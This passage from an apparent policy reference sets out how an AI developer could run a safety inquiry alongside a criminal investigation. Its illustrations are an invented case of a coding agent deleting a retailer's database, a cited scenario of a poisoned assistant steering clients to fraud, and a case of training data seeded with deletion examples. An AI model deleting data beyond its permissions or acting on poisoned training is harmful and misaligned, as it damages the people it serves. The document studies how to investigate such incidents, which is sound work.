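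It is better to protect statements made before the switch, and any evidence found through them, even when the speaker is later suspected of deliberate harm. Evidence obtained independently would stay unprotected, and speakers would lose protection only for knowingly false statements, so a saboteur who lied to mislead the inquiry would gain nothing from it. EU aviation law makes an exception for wilful misconduct, but such an exception would leave an innocent engineer to guess, before speaking, whether a stranger might later call her conduct deliberate.

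Some guilty people will still benefit. The developer should accept that in its own disciplinary cases, where the worst outcome is usually that someone keeps a job he should have lost. It can move him away from sensitive systems during the inquiry, as long as it also moves everyone with the same level of access, so that the decision doesn't rely on his confession. Legislators have a harder choice, because a statute that protects against derivative use may prevent a conviction. They could reserve that protection for people whom an investigator compels to answer, and give those who speak voluntarily only confidentiality and inadmissibility.

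### Running the interview

A safety interview at a private company should be voluntary. Threatening to fire engineers who refuse would produce more interviews, but prosecutors could still use the answers, and the engineers would not have chosen to take that risk.

The interviewer should give a warning before the first question and keep a record that the witness heard it. The ABA WCCC Working Group recommends speaking from a prepared text so that every witness hears the same thing. A sample script from ACC, an association of company lawyers, also mentions that government agencies may open investigations of their own. The wording below adapts these ideas to a safety inquiry and comes from no statute or published protocol. It assumes that the developer has signed a contract containing the promises:

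> I work for the safety inquiry, and I'm not your lawyer. We want to find out why the agent deleted the data and how to prevent it from happening again. You don't have to talk to me, and you can stop at any time or speak to a lawyer first. The company won't use what you tell me, or leads from it, to discipline you, unless you knowingly tell me something false. It can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere. We'll keep your account inside the safety team, with two exceptions. The law may force us to disclose it. And if it suggests that somebody else meant to cause harm or tampered with evidence, we may tell an outside decider, who can use it to investigate that person. I can't give you immunity. The police, regulators and courts haven't agreed to these promises, and prosecutors who obtain your account may be able to use it against you. You are free to report what you know to the authorities.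 Do you have any questions?

If a lawyer conducts the interview, she should add the standard explanation of who owns the privilege.

The interviewer should repeat the warning at the start of each later interview, and during an interview if the risk to the witness changes. This includes when:

- the lead notifies the outside decider of a possible trigger
- a regulator or the police ask for interview records, or suggest questions
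- the witness accuses someone else of deliberate harm
- the questions move from what happened to whether the witness herself was at fault

The interview should stop if the witness asks for a lawyer or starts to describe harm or tampering that she committed deliberately. Stopping lets her get advice before she makes her position worse, and limits the amount of protected material that could complicate a later case. The interview should also stop if the outside decider has opened an investigation of her. The interviewer must then tell her that her position has changed, and shouldn't continue with friendly questions about causes. If she has only accused her manager, she is still a witness, and the interview can continue after a fresh warning if she agrees.

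When the inquiry switches, the safety team should pause all interviews with the developer's staff until it has told each of them about the change. It should then seal the existing statements, list who has read each one, and attach the exact warning that the witness heard. The terms of that warning still apply, because a company can't fairly change its promise after the witness has given the statement it promised to protect. Nobody should destroy the statements to keep them from prosecutors, since that could be a crime.

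Safety engineers can keep using the sealed statements to work out causes. The adversarial investigators should start with the logs and conduct their own interviews under their own rules, as the police could at Shoreham. They should have to apply for any earlier statement they want, and a filter team should handle the material before any of it reaches them.

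## Passing evidence between the two inquiries

The engineer's interview is only a small part of what the safety team holds when an inquiry switches. The team also has the agent's logs, a saved copy of the agent, the settings history, its own test results, and pages of internal argument about what went wrong. Without any of this material, the adversarial investigators would have to collect the evidence again, and it may no longer exist. But giving them everything would make the promises to witnesses worthless.

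The AI bills and policy papers contain no rule for sorting this material, so the rule below adapts two precedents. The US Air Force gives its second board the factual part of the safety file but not the witness statements. In the Shoreham case, the judges released the cockpit film but not the pilot's account.

### Three classes of evidence

| Class | What belongs in it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses freely | Original logs, model snapshots, configuration and access records, physical facts such as the state of a server, messages that predate the inquiry | Nobody produced it in reliance on a promise |
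| Crosses after review | Test results, timelines, expert analyses, the agent's answers to the safety team's questions | It may repeat or reveal a protected statement |
| Stays behind | Protected statements, interview notes, drafts and deliberations | Witnesses and safety staff spoke on the understanding that it would stay private |

The safety review does not pass its deliberations to the adversarial investigation, because engineers need to try out theories that turn out to be wrong. If a prosecutor obtained a draft in which the engineers wrongly suspected a colleague, it could do her real damage.

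Analyses need review because a test can reveal what a witness said without quoting it. Suppose the safety team reruns the agent with the settings from March because the engineer mentioned the March test. The results don't quote her, but anyone who reads the test plan will ask why the team chose March. The agent's working notes from before the deletion are an ordinary log, but its later answers to the safety team belong in the second class because the team's questions, such as "Did anyone skip the access review?", may repeat what a witness said.

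The March test log itself is a harder case. Suppose it is on an old server that nobody copied on the first day, and the safety team learns of it only from the engineer. The team should copy and seal the log immediately, because it might otherwise disappear. Whether the log can then cross depends on whether the investigators would have obtained it without her:

- If the first day's copies already included the server, the log crosses with everything else from that server, without a note pointing to it.
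- If a request written before her interview covers it, such as a standing demand for all test results showing similar behaviour, it also crosses.
- Otherwise, the investigators can't use it against her.

Investigators may still be able to use the log against the engineer's manager. The interview warning in the previous section allows the safety team to tell the outside decider about somebody else's deliberate harm, so the log can go to the people investigating him, who shouldn't then investigate her. Using two teams is expensive, but a single team would have to either break the promise to the engineer or do without the log in the manager's case.

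None of this stops police with a valid warrant from taking the log from the server.

### How exposure undid Oliver North's conviction

In November 1986, a Lebanese newspaper reported that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Congress investigated the sales and the diversion of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987, it compelled Oliver North, a Marine officer and former member of the National Security Council staff, to testify for six days on live television. It granted him immunity from the use of his testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against him. An independent counsel was running a criminal investigation at the same time.

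The independent counsel's staff saw the danger early and recorded potential witnesses' statements before the immunised testimony became public. They describe this as "canning" the statements in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*. They also shielded prosecutors and investigators from the testimony and urged Congress to grant immunity sparingly.

The judge checked these precautions before the trial. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, he held two days of hearings, read the office's internal files on how it had insulated itself, and let the defence question the independent counsel under oath. He also reviewed two bound volumes which, according to the D.C. Circuit, set out the prosecutors' independent leads to every significant witness. He found the precautions effective, and in May 1989 a jury convicted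 North on three counts.

The next year, in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) vacated all three convictions. The judges accepted that the prosecutors had avoided significant exposure to the testimony, but many witnesses had watched it, read about it or studied it. The majority held that if a witness uses immunised testimony to refresh her memory or organise her account, the prosecution has used that testimony, even if everything she says is true. The judges imagined a witness who has forgotten an event, hears the defendant testify about it under immunity, and then remembers it in time for the trial.

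The trial judge had to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. On rehearing, the appeals court softened its ruling slightly. Prosecutors no longer had to show that a witness had either avoided the immunised testimony completely or given her whole account beforehand. But the court added the question of whether that testimony had motivated witnesses to come forward. The independent counsel concluded that meeting these requirements would be enormously burdensome, and the case against North ended.

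Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented, pointing out that North's lawyers couldn't identify any tainted testimony. Her objection is persuasive because the rule can free someone whose trial may have been fair. An inquiry designer should still plan for the majority's rule.

The related case of John Poindexter, North's former superior, shows how a friendly witness could exploit the rule. When prosecutors called North to testify, he claimed he couldn't separate his own memories from what he had heard in Poindexter's immunised testimony. The trial judge thought North was lying about this to help Poindexter, and let North testify. In *United States v. Poindexter*, the D.C. Circuit reversed every conviction because the prosecution hadn't proved that it had made no use of the immunised testimony.

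At an AI developer, a manager's friend could do the same after reading the manager's protected interview on a shared drive. Suppose 30 employees might testify, and each has an independent 5% chance of learning what the manager told the safety team. The chance that at least one learns it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Reducing each person's chance to 1% lowers this to about 26%. A firewall therefore has to keep protected statements from potential witnesses as well as from investigators.

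Since the North rule covers only testimony that the government compels, it wouldn't normally apply to the engineer's voluntary interview with a private company.

### Building the firewall

The procedure below combines the independent counsel's precautions with practical advice on AI incidents. It starts before anyone suspects a crime, because several steps cannot be done properly later.

1. **Seal copies on the first day.** Before the first interview, the safety team copies the logs, settings, access records and saved agent. It calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It gives the outside decider one sealed set and the list of hashes, so the developer can't later swap a file unnoticed. A hash can't show that the file was genuine when the team copied it, so the team should compare it with records from the cloud provider.
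2. **Write a dated list of what the team knows.** This covers the known facts, the searches the team already plans, and its requests for documents. The team adds a new dated version before each interview. It serves the same purpose as the independent counsel's two volumes of leads.
3. **Collect separate first accounts.** AI Investigations advises witnesses to write down what they remember before they discuss the incident with one another and, if possible, before they read the agent's output. The safety team seals these accounts. If a defendant later claims that a colleague's memory came from his interview, a judge or the filter team can compare her testimony with what she wrote on the first day, with her consent.
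4. **Label every file.** The label gives its class and says whether a witness led the team to it. In a case that the D.C. Circuit discussed, a federal prosecutor read three volumes of a defendant's testimony without knowing that the defendant had immunity. Another appeals court doubted that he could erase it from his mind.
5. **Record access.** The safety team notes who opened each protected statement and when, and who heard about it in a meeting. A judge may one day read this record.
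6. **Use separate staff after the switch.** Nobody who has read or heard a protected statement joins the adversarial investigation. The two teams need different managers and storage. They also shouldn't share an AI assistant that can search or remember both sets of files.
7. **Send the second class through a filter team.** These people work for neither inquiry and have no part in any decision to punish. They remove passages that reveal protected statements, then give a written reason for each item they release or withhold. The outside decider settles disputes.

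The filter team can give information away by what it selects. If it sends investigators one log line out of four million, they will know that someone thought it mattered. The team should therefore hand over material in the first class in bulk and let the investigators search it themselves. The list of withheld documents can also give information away, so each entry should use a description such as "analysis, three pages, draws on a protected statement", without naming the witness or the subject.

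US courts disagree about how far immunised testimony may influence a prosecutor. Some have said that a prosecution can continue if the influence was slight, while others have forbidden any use of the testimony, even to plan questions. The D.C. Circuit didn't settle the point in North's case, so the safest course is to keep protected statements from investigators altogether.

A small company may not have enough people for a filter team. The AI Investigations playbook is written partly for a single responder at three in the morning, who can still copy files, record hashes and write a dated list. The outside decider can supply the filter team later.

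### Saving AI evidence before it disappears

A saved snapshot of a model can be copied exactly, so each inquiry can test its own copy, unlike crash wreckage, which one investigator's test can spoil for the others. The adversarial investigators therefore rarely need the safety team's test results. They should start from the untouched snapshot, because a copy the safety team has already questioned may contain details from interviews.

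The model is only part of what produced the behaviour, and most of the rest disappears sooner. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank nine layers of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The last column applies their ranking to the invented case:

| Layer, shortest-lived first | Chance of saving it | What it could show about the deletion |
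|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory on the AI chips | Almost none without recording equipment already in place | The model's internal state as it chose to delete |
| 2. Context window, meaning everything the model was reading | Good if the system logged it, otherwise usually lost with the request | Whether the hidden text and the retailer's ban were both in view |
| 3. Network traffic and commands in transit | Only if someone was already capturing it | The exact delete command |
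| 4. Memory of the host computer | Possible in principle, with immature tools | What the agent software was about to do next |
| 5. Logs of requests and responses | Good, if logging was on | The order of events |
| 6. Documents the system searches | Good, but the collection keeps changing | Whether someone planted a false instruction there |
| 7. Agent's action records and long-term memory | Good, if the software kept them | Earlier steps towards the deletion |
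| 8. Model weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour | Easy for the developer, impossible for most others | Whether this version deletes data more often than the last |
| 9. Training data and history | The same | Whether someone trained the agent to delete |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence within reach first, even if other evidence is more valuable. They describe their workflow as a first scaffold and haven't tested it on a collection of real investigations, but the order is plausible and broadly matches the list in AI Investigations. That list also includes people's memories, but puts them last, even though AI Investigations says they decay within days. That seems too late, since some provider logs last for weeks. Witnesses can write their first accounts while a technician copies the files.

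Responders can also destroy evidence when they stop an agent. Killing the agent's process erases its context window, which is often the only record of why it acted. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's passwords and access keys at the services it uses, which stops the harm and leaves the context window intact. If that isn't enough, responders can disconnect the agent from the network or freeze its process. They should kill the process only if nothing else works, and should photograph the screen first if they can. If people are in physical danger, protecting them takes priority over preserving evidence.

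Ordinary recovery advice can conflict with preserving evidence. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, includes rolling back to an earlier model, swapping in a safe snapshot, and retraining. These are sensible ways to restore a service, but the team should first copy the faulty version and its settings.

### When the developer controls the evidence

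The retailer in the invented case has its own prompts, logs and database records. The developer has the weights and training data, and the outside decider starts with none of these. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call these grey-box, white-box and black-box access, respectively, and argue that access limits what an investigator can conclude. People harmed by an incident often can't get the evidence that could best explain it.

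They illustrate this with an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can reconstruct part of the path with medium confidence. A regulator that sees only the outputs can show that the behaviour is systematic, but can't tell whether the cause is the model or something the model read. By the time the regulator runs its tests, the provider has updated the model.

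Providers can make such updates without telling anyone, so an investigator may test a different model under the same name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record linking a particular behaviour to the exact model, settings, searchable documents and serving conditions that produced it. They say the field still lacks this capability. For now, a retailer should record the model name, version and settings, and send the provider a preservation request on the first day. AI Investigations warns that many providers may keep logs for 30 days or less.

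The problem is worse when the developer is also a suspect, because if it hosts the model, it can read the adversarial investigators' test prompts and work out their theory. A third party should run the snapshot on computers that the developer can't monitor. If the model is too large or valuable to move, the outside decider could require the developer to freeze a copy and let an independent technician supervise the tests. The final report should state which evidence came through the developer's hands and how confident the investigators are in each finding.

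### CIRCIA's split between reports and subpoenas

US cybersecurity law offers another way to sort information, by how the government obtained it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will generally require covered organisations in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These duties are not yet in force. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

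The statute sets out three routes:

| How CISA obtains the information | Use by regulators against the company | Use by prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| The company files a report | Forbidden if the report is the only source, unless the regulator lets companies meet its own reporting rules that way | They can't put the report in evidence, but can use its information to investigate crimes arising from the incident |
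| The company fails to report, then answers a direct request | The same | The same |
| The company answers only a subpoena | Allowed if CISA's director refers the information | Allowed on the same condition |

Under the U.S. Code's *Noncompliance with required reporting*, CISA can subpoena a company only if the company failed to make a required report and then didn't provide the information when asked directly. The director must issue the subpoena personally, and may pass the answers to the Attorney General or a regulator after determining that the facts "may constitute grounds" for prosecution or enforcement. This standard is low, but a named official has to decide that it has been met.

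The protection for reports is limited. The U.S. Code lets federal officials use reported information to investigate or prosecute an offence arising from the incident, with no exception for offences by the reporting company's own staff. The ban on use in evidence covers the report and material that the company created solely to prepare it, much like the ban in Moran's AI bill. Original logs stay open to discovery, which matches the first class of evidence above. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the proposed rule would also make companies keep incident records for two years, far longer than many AI providers' logs may last.

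CIRCIA gives companies a good reason to report promptly. It works less well for individual witnesses, because their employer's choices determine how their statements reach the government. If a developer ignored both its duty to report and CISA's request for information, its response to a subpoena could expose an engineer's account to prosecutors, even if she had cooperated from the start. An AI law could give companies the same incentive but protect witnesses' statements however the government obtained them.

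### Urgent warnings and evidence going the other way

The adversarial investigators will also find things the safety team needs. Suppose they search the manager's laptop and discover that he added the same deletion examples to the training data of an agent used by hospitals. They may want to keep this secret to keep any accomplice from destroying evidence, but the hospitals need to know immediately.

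A warning can usually leave out the facts that would damage the investigation. The hospitals need to know which product is affected, what it might do and how to stop it, but not whose laptop the investigators searched. CIRCIA similarly requires CISA to check each incident report immediately for a continuing threat and, where appropriate, to circulate anonymised technical warnings quickly. When CISA shares information from required reports with infrastructure operators or the public, it must conceal which victim supplied it.

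For AI incidents, a warning about possible death or serious injury should go out at once. The outside decider could allow a short delay for less serious risks if the investigators give written reasons. The same applies when someone reveals the danger in a protected interview. The safety team should issue the warning, base its wording on test results where possible, and record that the lead came from a protected statement. Otherwise, the adversarial investigators might treat the public warning as an independent source.

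The same three classes can apply to less urgent material passing from the adversarial team to the safety team. Logs and device records can be shared freely unless a court order or secrecy rule prevents it. Interviews with suspects and informants' names should stay with the adversarial team. That team also shouldn't suggest questions for safety interviews, because the interviews would then secretly become part of its case.

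### Private, secret and dangerous material

Besides evidence, the retailer's agent logs may include customers' addresses and employees' private messages. The safety team can replace names with consistent codes in the working copies, so that investigators can still follow one person's records. It must not change the sealed original, because even a small edit would alter the hash. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits what some online services can disclose about their users' communications, and CIRCIA leaves those limits in place.

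Developers will worry about trade secrets too. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning. CIRCIA lets a company designate its report as proprietary and exempts the report from freedom of information requests, and filing it doesn't waive trade secret protection. Model weights need stronger protection because anyone who stole them could run the model. Investigators can examine them in a secure facility without taking a copy away.

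Some logs contain working instructions for breaking into a system or getting past a model's safeguards. A filter team can remove these from most copies, but a defendant may need them to challenge the case. The North prosecution had a similar problem with classified documents. The judge ordered a secure facility where the defence could read them, but intelligence agencies refused to release certain details at trial, including the names of countries whose involvement was already public. According to the Office of Independent Counsel, the prosecutors had to drop the central charges of conspiracy and theft.

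An AI inquiry should therefore prepare a safe substitute early, such as a description of what the attack did and the results of an independent test. If the judge decides that the defence needs the actual instructions, its expert could examine them in the secure facility.

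## Making the handover and running both inquiries at once

Rules on evidence determine what the adversarial investigators may see, but they leave open who takes charge on the day of the switch, what witnesses are told about it, and which team goes first when both want to question the same engineer. No AI bill or policy paper sets out a handover, so the steps below are this reference's own. The procedure relies on the first-day copies, outside decider and filter team described earlier.

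### The handover, step by step

Suppose that on day 12 of the inquiry into the deleted customer database, the safety team finds that somebody used the manager's account to edit the settings log two hours after the deletion. Altering a record is a conduct trigger, so the lead has 24 hours to notify the outside decider.

1. The lead writes a finding of about a page. It describes the act, lists the evidence, and gives the innocent explanations that remain, such as someone else knowing the manager's password. Anything from a protected statement goes in a sealed annex.
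2. The outside decider states in writing whether to open an adversarial investigation, into whom and about which act. An investigation of the edited log isn't yet an investigation of the deletion.
3. A technician copies everything the safety team has gathered since the first day. The lead then tells every witness that a second inquiry has opened, what it is about, that earlier promises still hold, and that they may want a lawyer. The notice doesn't describe the evidence.
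4. The original files and devices go to a custodian who works for neither inquiry. The custodian signs for each item, checks its hash, and gives each team the copies it may have.
5. The outside decider names a lead for the adversarial investigation. The safety lead stays in post, and neither can give the other orders.
6. The outside decider settles disputes between them within 48 hours. In the meantime, nobody runs a test that could destroy evidence, and urgent safety warnings still go out.

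If the adversarial investigators need secrecy for a search, the notice can wait, but the safety interviews have to wait with it. Otherwise the safety team would be questioning people who had been given a description of the inquiry that was no longer true.

A private decision-maker can't bind the police, who may open their own case at any time. Houtman's thesis *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (2009), which draws on some 20 years in the Dutch aviation police, recommends that aviation organisations try to reach an agreement with police and prosecutors. An AI developer could seek a similar agreement that settles in advance who would hold the originals and how to warn other customers.

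### Choosing the decider

| Decider | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigator | Understands the technical evidence and can act at once | Depends on witnesses' goodwill, so has a reason to put the decision off |
| Company board | Can order staff to preserve evidence | May be judging its own managers |
| Regulator | Has legal powers and sees similar incidents elsewhere | Often enforces the rules as well, so witnesses may not trust it |
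| Prosecutor | Knows what a criminal case needs | Looks for somebody to charge, and may be under pressure to find one |
| Judge | Independent, and used to weighing competing interests | Slow, and sees only what others bring to court |

In New Zealand, the aviation regulator decided when information from a safety investigation could be used for law enforcement, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. The rule allowed this if someone had caused "unnecessary danger", which the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, interpreted as recklessness so that ordinary negligence would remain a safety matter. But the Civil Aviation Act still made carelessness an offence, and the authority thought this was why many people hesitated to report. Its restraint depended on the director's discretion, so a later director could have been stricter.

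Dutch prosecutors have less freedom to drop a case, because people harmed by an event can ask a court to overrule a decision not to prosecute. Houtman explains that prosecutors therefore need a police investigation before they can safely drop a case. If they decided when an AI inquiry should become adversarial, they would probably open many adversarial investigations just to justify not prosecuting.

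Judges can disagree with prosecutors and with each other. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, describes a Swiss case in which a prosecutor used a published safety report to charge an air traffic controller in 2014. A district court acquitted the controller in 2016 and recommended changes at the airport and the air traffic service. In 2018, a higher court found the controller negligent, and the controller appealed. By then, the case had lasted more than four years, far too long to wait before deciding whether to open an investigation.

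For AI, the best choice seems to be a standing panel made up of a retired judge, an engineer with no ties to the developer, and a former criminal investigator. They could decide by majority and publish any dissent once doing so would no longer harm the case. Small developers could share a panel. Courts would still decide whether anyone must hand over protected statements.

### TWA 800

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island on July 17, 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The possible causes were a bomb, a missile or a mechanical failure. Nobody knew whether the explosion was a crime or an accident, and the answer would determine which agency led the investigation.

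In practice, the FBI took control of the TWA 800 investigation because it had more people on Long Island than the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) employed in the whole country, according to AIN's *TWA 800... 10 years later* (2006). The NTSB later secured an agreement to run a parallel investigation. GAO (1999), Congress's investigative office, reported that the NTSB's chairman, James Hall, also blamed the FBI's control on the strong personality of its local chief, James Kallstrom, and the weak personalities of the board's own officials at the scene.

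The agreement didn't give the NTSB equal access. Michael Marx, the board's former chief metallurgist, told senators that the FBI banned cameras from the hangar where investigators were examining wreckage. He said FBI photographers had to take the pictures, and he understood that the prints couldn't leave the building (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800*, 2000). GAO found that the FBI had also withheld a CIA report from the board.

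In January 1997, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which investigates many explosions, concluded that a mechanical failure had caused the crash. Senator Charles Grassley accused the FBI of suppressing the ATF's report because prosecutors would have to give it to the defence in any trial. The FBI claimed it had sent the report to the NTSB, but the senator's staff found only an unsigned draft of the covering letter, and the NTSB had no record of receiving it. The dispute went to GAO, whose *ATF Report on TWA Flight 800* (1999) set out the question. A custodian who kept a signed list of document transfers could have established within minutes whether the NTSB had received the report.

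Grassley, who chaired the hearing, was a harsh critic of the FBI. Senator Strom Thurmond was more sympathetic. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, and a bomb exploded at the Atlanta Olympics ten days after the TWA crash. Thurmond thought the FBI was right to search hard for a bomb or missile, but he worried that a preoccupation with crime had delayed the correct answer.

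That seems a fair judgement. Suspicion was reasonable in July 1996, but Marx testified that it had become unreasonable by that autumn, when investigators had examined most of the wreckage and found no sign of a bomb or missile. Nobody outside the FBI had the job of reviewing the suspicion then. Not every delay was the FBI's fault, though. GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999) records that a 1980 Boeing study of fuel-tank heating didn't reach the NTSB until June 1999.

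### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft.

By March, the Justice Department was investigating the blowout, and the NTSB was still trying to find out who had worked on the plug. *Boeing has not handed over key documents* (McMichael and Deliso, 2024) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators the board had repeatedly asked Boeing for records of the work. A team of 25 handled the doors at the factory.

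The NTSB eventually collected statements from 24 door-team workers and many others, and interviewed 17 people from the production line. None of them said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Boeing had no record of the removal, although its rules required one. It kept security video for only 30 days, and the blowout happened more than three months after the work.

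Fear of prosecution may have kept someone quiet. A summary attached to AVweb's *NTSB Chair Not Pleased With Boeing's Cooperation On Door Plug Probe* suggested that the criminal inquiry might be hindering cooperation, but the NTSB did not mention this in its account of the interviews. The people interviewed may instead not have known what happened, since the most experienced door worker was on leave that day and the next, and no door-team member was on duty when someone closed the plug.

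Investigators learned more from text messages, photographs, badge logs and work orders, which showed that the plug was open by 10:53 a.m. on September 18, 2023, and still open at 5:09 p.m. the next day. A photograph sent at about 6:39 p.m. showed it closed, with no bolts in the three visible bolt locations. The NTSB could therefore place the closure within a 90-minute window without a confession. It also identified a cause without naming any individual, finding that Boeing hadn't provided the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow its parts-removal process. The same evidence would have been much less useful to a prosecutor looking for an individual to charge.

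On June 25, 2024, a Boeing executive told journalists that "the move crew closed the plug", referring to the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. Boeing had joined the safety inquiry as a party and agreed not to release investigative information. At the NTSB's hearing in August, the same executive agreed that the interviews hadn't shown who closed the plug. During a criminal inquiry, Boeing had publicly blamed a group of its own workers on evidence that didn't support the claim.

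The NTSB let Boeing remain a party to the investigation but cut off its access to the information the board was producing, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). The board would subpoena Boeing to appear at the hearing and bar it from questioning other participants. The NTSB also said it would give the Justice Department's fraud division details of Boeing's unauthorised releases. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) reported that the division was examining whether Boeing had breached a 2021 settlement over two fatal crashes.

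This narrow referral concerned what Boeing had told the press, and the NTSB didn't announce that it would hand over its witness interviews. An AI safety inquiry could make the same kind of referral without breaking its promises. But the 2021 settlement also required Boeing to cooperate with the Justice Department and report any evidence of fraud, according to a letter from Senators Warren and Blumenthal. A worker who talked to Boeing's managers therefore had some reason to think his words might reach prosecutors, whatever the NTSB did. When an AI developer is already under such an agreement, the safety interviewer should say so in the opening warning.

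### What happens to the safety inquiry

After the switch, the safety inquiry can stop, continue with lower priority, or continue as an equal.

| Arrangement | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | One team controls the evidence and questions each witness | Nobody is looking for faults that may hurt someone else |
| It has lower priority | Each dispute has an automatic winner | The safety team gets evidence late, or not at all |
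| It is an equal | Both teams can work at full speed | Witnesses face two sets of questions, and disputes need a referee |

Stopping the safety inquiry puts any other customers who use the same product at risk. Suppose 1,000 retailers run the coding agent, and each has a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing its data on any given day. If the safety team could have fixed the fault today but has to wait 60 days, about three more retailers will lose their data (1,000 × 60 / 20,000).

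An inquiry with lower priority can work only if the leading agency willingly shares its evidence. The FBI had no duty to share quickly, and according to *Witnesses*, by the NTSB's Mayer, the board's witness group received the FBI's witness documents in April 1998, about 21 months after the TWA crash. The documents covered 736 witnesses, some of whom had reported a streak of light, and those reports had started the missile theory.

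Giving the two inquiries equal status also has problems. Houtman reports that Dutch law gave neither inquiry priority, so when a Turkish Airlines jet crashed in February 2009, the safety board and the judicial authorities both claimed the flight recorders.

After an AI incident, the safety inquiry should usually continue alongside the adversarial investigation, with equal standing. Each team can work from its own copy of the agent and its logs, but both may need to interview the same engineer, and each interview may change what she remembers. If the fault could still hurt someone, the safety team should interview her first. Otherwise, the two leads should agree on an order or ask the outside decider to set one.

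### Going back when the suspicion fails

Suppose the adversarial investigators discover that a scheduled script edited the settings log, using a password the manager had saved in the script months earlier. This removes the grounds for suspecting him, and the investigators need a way to end the investigation.

The outside decider should review every open track at least every 60 days, the interval that American tax auditors use for their fraud plans. At each review, the adversarial lead should say what evidence supports the suspicion now, without relying on what made it reasonable at the start. In early 1997, a reviewer of the TWA case would have had the wreckage and the ATF's conclusion to consider. The FBI closed its case that November, after 16 months, having found no evidence of a crime.

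The FBI did explain why it closed its case. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1997) describes the details the FBI made public as extraordinary. The outside decider in an AI case should also publish reasons, unless this would expose an innocent suspect whose name isn't yet public. The manager should get a letter saying that the investigation of him is over, and his previous access to systems should be restored. The adversarial team should give the safety team its technical evidence within days, along with any witness accounts it can lawfully share. After the FBI closed its case, the NTSB waited about five months for the witness documents. New evidence could justify reopening the adversarial investigation, but a new theory about old evidence shouldn't be enough.

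Some losses are permanent. The manager's colleagues will remember that he was a suspect. Witnesses will have compared notes or read the news, and logs that nobody thought to save will have expired. The engineer may never speak freely again, so the safety team should give her a fresh warning and not pretend that nothing has changed.

Doubts about the record can last even longer. Years after the TWA inquiry ended, petitioners asked the NTSB to reconsider its findings and offered 20 FBI witness interviews that they said the board had never had. When one agency has held back evidence from another, outsiders have reason to doubt that the record is complete.

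### Does prosecution silence witnesses?

Much of this procedure rests on the belief that people stop talking when prosecutors appear. *Procedural Justice for All*, a paper on legal anxiety in European aviation, notes that scholars have long made this argument. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, claim that when court proceedings threaten to expose people who use confidential systems, reporting drops dramatically or dries up completely. The best-known figures come from Denmark and the Netherlands:

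| Group | What changed | Reported effect | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish air traffic controllers | Law made reports confidential and non-punitive in 2001 | From 15 reports a year to 980 | Reporting became compulsory, with electronic forms and new staff |
| Danish flight reports | Same law | Up by more than 75% | Reporting became compulsory |
| Dutch air traffic controllers | Prosecution over a 1998 incident | Down by 50% | Sources disagree about when the fall happened |
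| Two Dutch airlines | Judicial inquiries after accidents | No fall that the airlines could see | One airline ran a campaign for more reports |

The Danish total rose to about 65 times the old number, but the two totals cover different mixes of events. Reports of losses of separation, when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, roughly tripled, from 15 in the year before the change to 40 to 50 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E. The old total was also 15, so nearly all the other new reports seem to concern events that controllers hadn't previously reported.

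Denmark changed several things at once. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains that the new law, in force from August 2001, made it illegal not to report. The air traffic service also set up an investigation department with six investigators and recording specialists, briefed every controller, and told people what had happened to their reports. Any of these changes could have increased reporting, so the figures show that the whole package worked, but not how much of the rise came from protection against prosecution.

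The Dutch case began on December 10, 1998, when a Delta Air Lines jet aborted its takeoff at Schiphol because a Boeing 747 on tow was crossing the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, though the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) lists two. In November 2002, a court found them guilty but imposed no punishment.

Moxon, writing for FlightGlobal, cites Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, as the source for the 50% fall in reports. He also quotes the head of the Dutch air traffic service, who said it was "still suffering". Material from the Dutch service on SKYbrary dates the fall to after the 2002 convictions. But Houtman's chart of the service's reports shows the dip in 2001, before the final verdict, so the verdict can't have caused it, though the prosecution could have. Without a comparison group, it's also hard to rule out an ordinary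 fluctuation.

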